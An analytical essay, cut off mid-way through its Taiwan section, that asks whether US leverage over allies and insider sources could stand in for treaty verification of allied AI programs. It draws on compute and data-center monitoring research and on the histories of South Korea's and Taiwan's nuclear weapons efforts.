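# Alliance Dependence and Insider Sources as a Way to Monitor Allied AI Programs

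## What monitoring an ally's AI program would require

Treaty verification means the agreed measures, such as declarations and inspections, that parties use to check each other's compliance. The United States has sometimes used other means to police a dangerous technology among its allies. In the 1970s and 1980s, it found and stopped nuclear weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Both governments depended on the United States for protection, reactors and fuel, and American officials could learn what was happening inside the institutes doing the work.

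Many allies now depend on American chips and cloud companies for their AI. This raises the question of whether the old combination of leverage and embedded sources could work again and do the job of treaty verification for an allied AI program. An allied AI program is the development of advanced AI by a government or company in a country that has a defense treaty or close security ties with the United States. Leverage is the ability to change an ally's conduct by threatening to withhold what it depends on, or by offering more of it. An embedded source is a person or company working inside a program who can tell an outside government what happens there, whether secretly, by contract or by law. Examples include a spy and a cloud company that has to report its largest customers.

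Leverage is already a familiar idea in US policy on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of leverage" in AI exports, a middle course between keeping the technology among a few close allies and selling it widely. The think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. (Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, that trains and runs AI models.) Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration was restricting allies' access to the most powerful American models, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access even after it lifted export controls on two of them.

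Nobody appears to have proposed pairing this leverage with insider sources as a substitute for verification. The closest proposal is O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), under which states would regulate their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), share the benefits, and keep advanced chips from states that refuse to join. To catch lapses among members, O'Keefe lists expert inspections, peer reviews, and the intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy of the most influential members, such as the United States. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. The plan contains both parts of the alliance model, but it also includes formal inspections and relies on standards that members have already negotiated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a similar penalty, barring chip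 imports by states without certified regulation, and leaves the certifying to an international agency.

### What goes into a model, and what shows from outside

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, which set the strength of the connections between the simple processing units of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers produce them. Developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the data through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Post-training then refines the model with narrower data or with rewards for good answers, which takes less compute but a lot of human labor. Finally, the developers connect the model to other software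 and release it or keep it for their own use. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

An AI program's chips and the buildings that house them are the clearest evidence of its activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for monitoring compute first. Frontier training requires compute, compute takes up physical space, inspectors can count it, and suppliers can withhold it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

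Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the largest sites draw as much power as small cities. Outsiders with no special access can find many of them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says the group buys satellite images and looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Permits for the diesel generators often give the site's address and owner. Epoch uses the number and size of the fans to estimate how much power the computers use, and it thinks four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. As of December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 79%, and an intelligence agency would presumably do better.

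Epoch expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and even at a site it has studied closely, it sometimes cannot tell who uses the machines because rental deals are often secret. A satellite image can show that a data center full of chips stands in an allied country, but finding out whose model is training there requires information from the operator, the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it. The operator may come from a different country than the site.

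People and ideas are harder to monitor than buildings. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the researchers who matter at the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough to watch in principle. But he also cites a finding that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a program trying to advance the frontier needs larger tests, which make it easier to detect.

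Data, algorithms and finished weights leave almost no physical trace, since anyone who holds them can copy them. Developers can also reduce the amount of hardware they need in one place. One way is distillation, in which they train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Developers can also spread training over several data centers or rent computing power. The Korea Economic Institute (2026) points out that long-term access to someone else's chips builds up AI capability without any hardware crossing a border, so the question changes from "What has moved?" to "Who can access which compute resources?"

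### Five tasks

"Monitoring" lumps together jobs that call for different tools. For an allied AI program there are five:

1. Noticing that the program exists.
2. Establishing what it is doing: what it trains, on how many chips, for whom.
3. Deciding that this breaks a rule.
4. Making the ally stop.
5. Confirming that it has stopped.

Leverage is mainly useful for making an ally stop a program. A supplier can also require an inspection before the next shipment, which helps to establish what a program is doing and to confirm that it has ended. Leverage does not help to reveal a program that nobody suspects. It is also limited in AI because installed chips keep working after the supplier stops shipping more, and an embargo does not erase model weights the ally already has. Leverage should therefore be strongest over an ally that still needs more chips, or that rents its compute from a US operator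 who can switch it off. This is an inference from the technology, and the US policies that would test it are recent.

An embedded source, whether a company or a person, is suited to noticing a program and establishing what it does. A compute provider knows its customers and how many chips they use for how long. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting scheme that would use this knowledge, in which developers would give notice before training a highly capable model and compute providers would check the notice before granting access. An engineer on the project knows what the model is for, which may not be clear from a usage log. Confirming that a program has stopped is harder, because someone inside an institute can report that her team has disbanded but may not know whether a second team has started work elsewhere.

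Insider sources can provide facts about an ally's AI program, and the ally's dependence can be used to put pressure on it, but someone still has to define what the ally is not allowed to do. Without that definition, no one can judge whether the program breaks a rule.

### Treaty verification for AI

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early survey of how states might check compliance with an AI treaty. It covers ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers, sorted into three groups by how much cooperation each method needs.

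National technical means do not require the monitored state's consent. In arms control, the term refers to the ways a state gathers information with its own capabilities, such as satellites and intercepted communications. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence, and they put whistleblowers in the same group. They also describe a way to evade each method. A government could build its data center underground and pump the heat into a large body of water, place it inside a power plant, or buy the chips through shell companies. It could reduce the risk from whistleblowers by keeping the organization small.

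Inspectors could visit data centers, chip factories and AI developers only if the suspected state let them in. They would match the identifiers on chips against a declared inventory, read activity logs and interview staff. One precedent is New START, the US-Russian nuclear treaty, which allowed 18 on-site inspections a year. Even with inspections, the state could falsify the logs or move the work to an organization that never registered as an AI developer.

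The hardware group consists of chips that report their location and chips that send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. The closest thing to a working example is Nvidia graphics cards that could detect when their owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Manufacturers would have to agree to build in such features, and the chips already in circulation lack them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give a fuller survey in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They divide the problem into checking that a state's declared uses of compute are what it claims and checking that it has no undeclared ones. Three of their six layers of verification rely on devices in or around the chips, and three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The devices will probably remain possible to circumvent until research advances a good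 deal. The human methods could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), whistleblowers and interviews are likely to be critical if governments need verification soon.

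So insiders are already part of treaty verification, and they are the part closest to ready. The alliance model relies on the ally's dependence instead of its consent, and on Washington's own judgment instead of a finding that all parties can examine. Baker and colleagues note that a state may be able to use its intelligence services unilaterally, but that third parties will find the results harder to verify. If the United States ever had to assure China that no American ally was running a forbidden program, Beijing would have to take much of that assurance on trust. The treaty model has a gap in enforcement, where the ally's dependence gives Washington strong leverage. Wasil and colleagues treat what to do after someone finds a violation as a separate question and leave it to future work.

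### The missing rule

In the nuclear cases, Washington could point to something the ally was not supposed to do. The United States has tried for decades to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons "among friends and foes alike", in the words of a Hudson Institute report. An essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the arrangement with allies transactional because a country that wanted NATO's protection had to give up nuclear ambitions. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons turned the norm into law for the states that joined. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accounts for, monitors and inspects nuclear material, and these safeguards gave outsiders a standard for judging a suspicious reactor or laboratory.

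There is no agreed rule on what an ally may not build in AI. The most prominent recent understandings are between rivals, and neither limits development. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The same month, Martin and Kelly (2026) were still arguing in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is rational for both countries.

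Washington even faults allies for doing too little in AI. Axios describes an administration that wants partners to help the United States win the AI race and that criticizes Europe for lacking a robust AI industry of its own. By contrast, an American president in 1976 would have been very unlikely to push South Korea to strengthen its plutonium program.

Any test of the alliance model therefore needs a hypothetical rule. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* from which three such rules can be adapted, though they concede that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

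One is a cap on training compute. The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform, which is less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model. How visible a violation would be depends heavily on where the cap sits, as a rough calculation shows. An H100 performs at most about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. If 1,000 of them run at half that speed, the time to reach the cap is

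10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days.

Such a cluster would need perhaps two megawatts, far below the size at which Epoch's coverage becomes dependable, so the evidence would have to come from chip sales, the operator or the staff. If the cap were 10^27 instead, 100,000 chips would need nearly four months to reach it, at a site of well over 100 megawatts that a satellite could find.

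The second candidate is the draft's ban on research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Much of this research can be done with eight chips, so outside observation would reveal little. Scher later cataloged 28 ways to verify such a ban and put whistleblowers at the top of the list for covert projects. He also expects AI systems to take over a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it. If they do, a forbidden project will need fewer people, so there will be fewer who could report it.

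The last is a duty to declare large clusters. Scher and colleagues would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A milder rule for allies could require only that owners report any cluster above an agreed size. Nobody would need to know what the chips are computing, because an undeclared cluster is a violation whatever runs on it, and the companies that sold the chips or host them would often know it was there. With a threshold as low as 16, though, many of the violators would be university departments that forgot to report their clusters.

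## South Korea's nuclear program, 1974 to 2004

In the early 1970s, South Korean President Park Chung-hee began a secret effort to build nuclear weapons. American officials learned of it in 1974. By the end of 1976, they had pressed him into giving up a French plant for separating plutonium and then suspending the weapons program. South Korean scientists later ran small experiments with plutonium and enriched uranium without reporting them, and most of this work came to light only in 2004. South Korea is therefore an example of both success and failure in using an alliance to monitor an ally.

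### Why Park wanted a bomb

Park doubted that the United States would keep protecting him. Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents, traces this doubt largely to early 1970, when the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 U.S. troops in South Korea, a decision Park strongly opposed. The United States had already reacted cautiously to clashes with North Korea in 1968 and 1969, and the fall of South Vietnam in the spring of 1975 made American promises look even weaker.

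*Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes the program, known as Project 890, based on a CIA report of June 1978. One physicist, helped by an explosives technician, had worked on a bomb design since 1972. Park authorized a proper design effort in December 1974, and it grew to about fifty scientists and technicians. A separate missile team had more than 250 people by mid-1976.

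The bomb also needed plutonium, which forms in uranium fuel while a reactor runs. Chemically separating the plutonium from used fuel, called reprocessing, requires a specialized plant, and South Korea was looking for one abroad. In January 1972 it approached two American companies and a Japanese one (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*). The US government objected, and by May South Korea was talking to France.

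### How Washington found out

The earliest known warning came in July 1974, when the outgoing American ambassador, Philip Habib, reported a "visceral feeling" at the embassy that most senior South Korean defense planners wanted to be able to produce nuclear weapons eventually. His sources included a newspaper editorial and conversations with South Korean diplomats. An official in the Foreign Ministry's treaties office had disclosed that the defense ministry and the Korean CIA opposed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). American diplomats at the IAEA added that Korean experts were exploring reprocessing technology in Western Europe, with the aim of building a plant at home.

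More specific leads followed that autumn. Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea power reactors, and its ambassador told Habib's successor, Richard Sneider, that the Koreans were also "anxious" to buy a research reactor. Canada was reluctant to sell one because India had used a Canadian research reactor to make the plutonium for its nuclear test that May. In November, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's staff reported to him that Park had told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. American intelligence had also learned that South Korea was negotiating with France for a reprocessing plant. A French diplomat, Xavier de Nazelle, then confirmed this to the head of the US arms control agency during talks about common export rules.

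In January 1975 the intelligence agencies concluded in a joint study that South Korea could have nuclear weapons, and missiles to carry them, within ten years. The November report had put the date at 1980 if Seoul violated its safeguards, so the agencies were more certain that a program existed than of how far along it was.

Park had kept the program secret for several years, but according to Burr, his government's attempts to buy sensitive technology let American officials start "connecting the dots". Every foreign seller was a potential source, and some of the sellers' governments were American allies with their own reasons to worry. Hayes and Moon report that Korean weapons engineers decided against using American technology to modify a missile-tracking radar because they thought it would "run too high a risk of exposing the program".

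It is harder to tell how much secret informants contributed. Censors removed most of the details from the embassy's fullest report on the program, and as of 2017 the CIA was still withholding the January study. By 1978 the agency knew that the warhead team "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence". That would be difficult to learn without inside sources, so the agency probably had some by then. In the documents released so far, the early leads come mostly from diplomats, foreign suppliers and Park's indiscretion.

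### Pressure on Seoul

Sneider wanted a "direct, early, and firm" approach, but the State Department began with a legal argument. In June 1975 it told Seoul that the two countries' existing nuclear agreement gave the United States a veto over reprocessing any fuel from American-supplied reactors. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memo by Lodal and Elliott of Kissinger's staff, called this a "tortured interpretation", but Seoul accepted it.

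Kissinger then hesitated, and State Department officials wondered whether he feared putting too much pressure on an ally that was already uncertain of American support. Lodal and Elliott told him he could either use America's "special leverage" to stop the French plant or rely on South Korea's treaty obligations, which some in Congress regarded as "paper assurances". They thought the United States could probably persuade South Korea to defer the plant, but they were pessimistic about the longer term because Park's reasons for wanting a weapon would remain.

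Kissinger chose to pressure the South Koreans, and late that summer Sneider asked them to cancel the plant. He could warn them that Congress would otherwise block loans from the Export-Import Bank, the US government's export lender, for new reactors. He could also offer American support for talks on a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region.

On September 8, Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong refused. He said that the plant was only for "study and research purposes", that Japan was doing the same thing without having joined the NPT, and that canceling would damage Seoul's credibility with France. Sneider answered that South Korea was now risking the loan for its second nuclear power reactor (Kori-2) and possibly all future American support for its nuclear energy program.

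The Americans made more headway in October by pointing to how much plutonium the plant could produce. South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, maintained that the plant was too small to produce material for weapons. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium if it ran without interruption for a year. That is enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and said that if Washington insisted, canceling "might be necessary".

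This argument did not depend on knowing what Park intended, because South Korean officials could not deny what the plant was able to make, even if they denied wanting a bomb. It also explains why South Korea's offer to let American inspectors in did not reassure US officials. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, told a visiting Korean that the problem was a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, not the quality of the safeguards. Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, a memo to Kissinger, also warned that American inspectors might end up vouching for a program that their own government distrusted, and that South Korea could later throw out the restrictions and keep the plant.

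Hahm did not make the decision, and on October 23 Lho refused again. Habib and Lord thought the refusal contained "an element of bluff" and recommended a tougher warning: if the plant went ahead, Washington would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, and future government-to-government cooperation on nuclear energy would be in doubt. They did not propose to cut off fuel already under contract, end private nuclear trade or threaten the defense relationship. But their talking points did mention that an independent supply of plutonium could "seriously affect our political and security relationships", so the Koreans could easily have inferred that the defense relationship might also be at risk.

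The State Department's science bureau had doubts. It pointed out that Park might not have firmly decided to build a weapon and might only want the option of building one later. It also questioned how far the United States could legitimately push an NPT member to give up a small plant that appeared consistent with peaceful use.

Kissinger approved the tougher approach on December 2. By January 14, 1976, South Korea's deputy prime minister was telling Sneider that his government had come a "long way" toward reversing its position, according to a cable in the State Department's *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* papers. He asked the Americans not to push too fast. Sneider replied that a visit by a high-level group from Washington later that month should be enough to settle the matter. Seoul canceled the French plant by the end of January.

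### Why France and Canada mattered

The threat to withhold a reactor loan is weak if another country will sell the reactor. Habib and Lord acknowledged that alternative suppliers reduced American leverage, and French companies were already discussing reactor sales with Seoul. In the missile program, the Koreans had bought rocket-propellant manufacturing technology from a French company after the United States opposed the sale of a propellant plant from California.

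South Korea signed its reprocessing contract with the French firm Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles in April 1975. French officials told Washington that they would not object if Seoul canceled, provided the firm recovered the roughly $4 million it had spent. Lodal and Elliott worried about who would pay. In their later version of the memo, they reported finding no reasonable way to cover the cost, since Congress would interpret a direct payment as "buying them off".

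French politics also hindered the project. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's own nuclear force, while France's atomic energy commission and his Gaullist allies wanted to keep exporting. According to Choi and Lee, he avoided a confrontation by delaying approval of the plant and asking President Gerald Ford to make Seoul cancel it. In December 1975, the French firm told a senior official of South Korea's atomic research institute that Giscard was holding up the project because he doubted its purpose was purely peaceful.

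Choi and Lee argue that Seoul gave up when it became clear that France would not deliver. This is hard to test cleanly because American threats sharpened in the same month. But American pressure had failed in September and October, when the French deal still looked viable, which suggests that the loan alone would not have been enough. To keep Paris on its side, the State Department told its diplomats in a telegram that the United States was not trying to shut French companies out of the Korean market for reactors and fuel.

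Canada also had leverage because South Korea wanted Canadian heavy-water reactors. These run on natural uranium, which many countries sell, so they would have reduced South Korea's dependence on American enriched fuel. Canada obtained a veto over reprocessing the fuel from its reactors and delayed signing a nuclear cooperation agreement while the question of the French plant was unresolved. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister, Allan MacEachen, later agreed that together the allies had dealt the Korean plans a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

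That was an exaggeration, since Project 890 continued for most of another year. American officials warned their Korean counterparts that the project threatened the alliance, and Park suspended it in December 1976. The CIA thought the weapons team's poor performance and the lack of an immediate need for a bomb had also made him willing to stop. Hayes and Moon think American reassurance mattered most. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, the United States sent warships and flew daily B-52 practice runs, a stronger response than Park had anticipated. If they are right, American leverage came as much from offering more protection as from threatening to withhold help.

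### What the treaty added

South Korea signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it for almost seven years. Its National Assembly approved the treaty on March 19, 1975, and the government completed ratification on April 23. Jang (2017), in *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime*, uses Korean and Canadian archives to show that Canada did more than the United States to secure ratification. On January 20, Canada warned that it would reconsider the reactor sale if Seoul did not ratify. Four days later, the State Department told Canadian diplomats that it had not made ratification a condition of any of its dealings with South Korea. Kissinger did not instruct his embassy to press for ratification until March 4, and Park gave his approval on March 7, after his ministers had agreed. Jang's chronology makes it hard to give Washington the main credit, though Choi and Lee describe the pressure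 as a joint American and Canadian effort.

South Korea continued its weapons program after joining the treaty. The treaty did not prohibit the French plant, and the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for it in September 1975. Seoul could argue that treaty membership entitled it to the technology, and Washington was in effect demanding more than the treaty required.

The treaty banned South Korea from building a bomb and placed its nuclear material under inspection. Burr points out that Park would have had to renounce the treaty before taking the final steps to a weapon, which would have set off a crisis with Washington and the region. The treaty also required South Korea to report what its laboratories did with uranium and plutonium, a requirement that became important decades later.

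### The experiments disclosed in 2004

In June 1978, after what it called a "careful search of all available information", the CIA found no evidence that South Korea was designing weapons, trying to acquire enrichment technology or pursuing a reprocessing plant. Within a year or so, scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had begun an enrichment experiment. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from its natural level of about 0.7%. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to around 90%. In 1982, KAERI scientists also separated plutonium.

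The details are in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004):

| Unreported activity | When | Amount | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium powder, barely enriched | It asked about open-source information, and Seoul declared the work in October 2004 |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | South Korean statements and inspections in 2004 |
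| Plutonium separation | April–May 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel | Environmental samples from 1997 onward, and Seoul's admission in March 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | Early 2000 | 200 mg, about 10% uranium-235 on average and up to 77% | Seoul's declaration of August 23, 2004 |

The plutonium experiment took place at a research reactor in Seoul that was already under safeguards. Scientists irradiated a small fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, dissolved it and tried to extract the plutonium. In its report to the IAEA of May 31, 1982, South Korea stated that the assembly was still in the reactor. The following year it reported discarding the assembly as if it had never been irradiated.

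In November 1997, inspectors' samples from the shielded chambers beside the reactor revealed two particles containing plutonium. The sampling technique was fairly new, so the IAEA treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked for an explanation that December. South Korea admitted the experiment on March 31, 2004.

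The IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser center in December 2002 and again in April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol entered into force on February 19, 2004. This supplementary agreement requires a state to declare more of its nuclear activities, including research that uses no nuclear material, and gives inspectors access to more places. South Korea let inspectors into the laser center in March, but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It disclosed the laser enrichment in that declaration, which it submitted in August. The government said it had discovered the experiments only that June. About 14 scientists had taken part, authorized only by KAERI's president.

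The protocol thus led directly to the laser disclosure, though the IAEA had been trying to look inside the center for more than a year before. It contributed less to the plutonium case, because the decisive samples and the IAEA's request for an explanation both came before it took effect, although the prospect of wider inspections may have encouraged Seoul to answer. The IAEA board's conclusion that the affair demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol" (IAEA 2004) therefore fits the laser case better than the plutonium case.

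None of this brought South Korea close to a bomb. Ingersoll calculates that 0.7 grams is about one ten-thousandth of the plutonium in a single weapon. The board called the failure to report a matter of "serious concern" but noted that the amounts were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. Still, the episode surprised close observers of the country. Most analysts had assumed that Seoul would keep its scientists strictly within the rules, according to the Nautilus Institute's *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures*. The IAEA's report does not mention an informant or an American intelligence tip in any of the cases.

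### The five tasks in South Korea

The program was noticed in 1974 largely because South Korea had to buy a plant and reactors abroad. Foreign purchases gave much less warning of the later experiments, which were small enough for one institute to carry out, although the laser program did receive some foreign help. By analogy, an ally's AI program should be easier to notice if the ally still has to buy chips than if its researchers already have all the compute they need.

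Washington learned about Seoul's purchases from French and Canadian officials, and probably learned about the weapons team from insiders. The IAEA had to rely on swabs, records and interviews. Washington also decided for itself what counted as a violation. In 1975 it judged the kind of plant it tolerated in Japan to be unacceptable in South Korea, which Korean officials resented. In 2004 the IAEA could instead cite specific reports that South Korea had been legally required to file but had not.

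The United States needed the reactor credits, the cooperation of two other suppliers and a renewed show of American protection to make Seoul stop. The alliance model did worst at confirming that it had stopped. The CIA's 1978 assessment may well have been accurate when the agency wrote it, but it could not rule out later work by a few scientists. The plutonium experiment in Seoul stayed hidden for 15 years, even though South Korea hosted tens of thousands of American troops, until inspectors took swipe samples in the right room.

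## Taiwan's nuclear program, 1966 to 1988

Taiwan spent about two decades trying to gain the ability to build a nuclear weapon, and for much of that time the United States was receiving inside information about the effort. American officials protested in 1973, 1976, 1977 and 1978, and each time Taiwan's government promised to comply. The work stopped for good only in 1988, after the CIA had secretly taken an informant, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, out of the country. Taiwan is a better test of what people inside a program can add than South Korea, where most of the early warnings came from foreign suppliers and diplomats.

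Taiwan started its nuclear program in response to China's. The Chinese Nationalists had held only Taiwan since losing the civil war to the communists in 1949, and Beijing tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. In 1966 President Chiang Kai-shek started a secret project to lay the technical groundwork for a Taiwanese weapon, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, a 2025 CNN report. In 1969 Canada sold a research reactor to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which the military controlled. Declassified documents collected in Burr's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (2007) show that India used the same reactor model for its 1974 test, and that American intelligence thought Taiwan's reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

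After President Nixon visited Beijing in February 1972, Washington had a special reason to worry about a Taiwanese bomb. It could have spoiled the new relationship with China or drawn the United States into a war. Taiwan relied on the United States for protection, weapons, power reactors and the enriched uranium to run them.

### Who told Washington what

Foreign officials and members of Taiwan's own elite were willing to talk, which made the program "relatively transparent" in the words of Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*. These are the main sources that have come to light:

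| When | Source | What Washington learned |
|---|---|---|
| April 1966 | John McCullen, an American on an IAEA team studying sites for power reactors | Taiwan's military wanted a site for an extra reactor |
| June 1966 | Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with contacts in the security bureaucracy | Chiang himself was driving a weapons project, although a vice minister of defense thought it impractical |
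| November 1972 | E. Abel, science counselor at the West German embassy | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German firm |
| 1976–1977 | IAEA inspectors | Signs of secret reprocessing work, and a way out of the reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover |
| 1970s | Probably at least one agent, still unidentified | Not public |
| 1980s | Chang Hsien-yi, INER's deputy director | Purchases, projects and what officials said in meetings |

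The professor's information was very good, but it changed very little. In early 1967 Taiwan was close to buying a reactor from the West German company Siemens. A Taiwanese official told the US embassy that the purchase had nothing to do with weapons research. The embassy did not believe him and wanted the State Department to block the sale. The department replied that possible weapons research was not relevant, and that the United States could not object in good faith as long as the West Germans insisted on IAEA safeguards.

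The State Department had declined to stop the purchase, but the deal fell through anyway, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, Ta-You Wu, persuaded him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with Washington. Some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* (Institute for Science and International Security, 1997).

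Abel's tip had a much quicker effect. It identified a particular plant and supplier, and by 1972 the opening to Beijing had made the matter more important to Washington. The State Department protested in Bonn and Taipei. Taiwanese officials described the plant as small, but the Americans had information that it could reprocess fifty tons of fuel a year. The West German Foreign Office pressed the supplier, UHDE, to withdraw. The Americans learned on February 7, 1973, that it had done so, and the next day Taiwan's foreign minister announced that his government had decided not to buy the plant. As in South Korea, the supplier's government gave the United States both information and a means of pressure.

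The unidentified agent is harder to assess. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, concludes that Chang was not yet spying in the 1970s, although many people assumed he was, and that another spy or spies probably informed Washington then. Chang told Cheung that the CIA had tried to meet him in 1969 or 1970, while he was training at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. A man from "a company" with an interest in nuclear power invited him to lunch, and he declined.

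By September 1976 the State Department believed it had "conclusive evidence" that INER was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. An agent may have supplied some of that evidence, but it is unclear how much, because there were other sources. American embassies in Europe had reported talks with suppliers that summer, and the head of IAEA safeguards had come back from Taiwan with suspicions.

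### The secret agreement of 1977

Between the early suspicions and Chang's defection, a period that accounts of the case tend to skip, Taiwan accepted some of the most intrusive inspections that any American ally had faced. After Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA came under pressure to cut its ties with Taipei. The United States therefore began sending its own teams of scientists and diplomats, the first in November 1973. That team picked up hints that some officials saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open. The foreign minister assured it that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea.

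In September 1976, after another American protest, Taiwan promised that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son and successor, gave the ambassador his personal assurance. Within months the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

A second American team visited Taiwan in January 1977. When it explained which kinds of research Washington no longer accepted, INER's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". In March an inspector, most likely from the IAEA, told an American official about an unguarded exit at the fuel pond, where used fuel cools after it leaves the reactor. Someone could have taken fuel rods out that way for reprocessing, though no one had found any missing.

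That month the Carter administration gave up on narrow promises and demanded a change in the whole direction of Taiwan's nuclear research. Burr describes the terms. Taiwan was to:

- place all its present and future nuclear facilities under its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States;
- suspend the research reactor and send its plutonium to the United States;
- end work on plutonium, uranium enrichment and the production of heavy water;
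- avoid anything that, after consultation with Washington, turned out to be useful for a nuclear explosive.

The State Department even drafted the reply it wanted. Chiang accepted the basic demands in April, and the two sides recorded them in an exchange of secret notes. Taiwan shut down the reactor and told most of INER's staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. It also ended the Dutch deal and closed a laboratory that could separate small amounts of plutonium.

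The State Department's December 1977 cable, *The Taiwan Research Reactor*, sets out the conditions for restarting the reactor. IAEA inspectors would measure the spent fuel, watch workers move it into dry storage, and seal each storage location. Only about 50 fuel elements could remain in the pond at any time. The United States would keep "unlimited access" to every nuclear facility in Taiwan. These methods were close to those of treaty verification, but the United States alone set the rules.

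### Why the agreement failed

Albright and Stricker find that the agreement forced a temporary halt to secret weapons work because Taipei wanted to avoid a deeper diplomatic crisis. They find that it eventually failed on technical grounds because its ambiguities left Taiwan room for interpretation. The declassified cables show several of these gaps.

The line between permitted and forbidden research was not always clear. In the summer of 1978, an American team found Taiwanese scientists working on laser enrichment. The State Department's *Follow-up to Nuclear Team Visit* (1978) acknowledged that some of this work might fall in a "grey area", and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted that Taiwan had not deliberately evaded the agreement. He still warned Chiang, by then president, that another such case would force Washington to consider ending nuclear exports. The cable also objected that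 a laboratory designed to make plutonium metal, which has few uses outside weapons, had not switched to other work after 15 months.

Chiang was angrier than the ambassador had ever seen him. He complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". But within a week he gave his firmest assurance yet that his government had "no intention whatsoever" of developing nuclear weapons.

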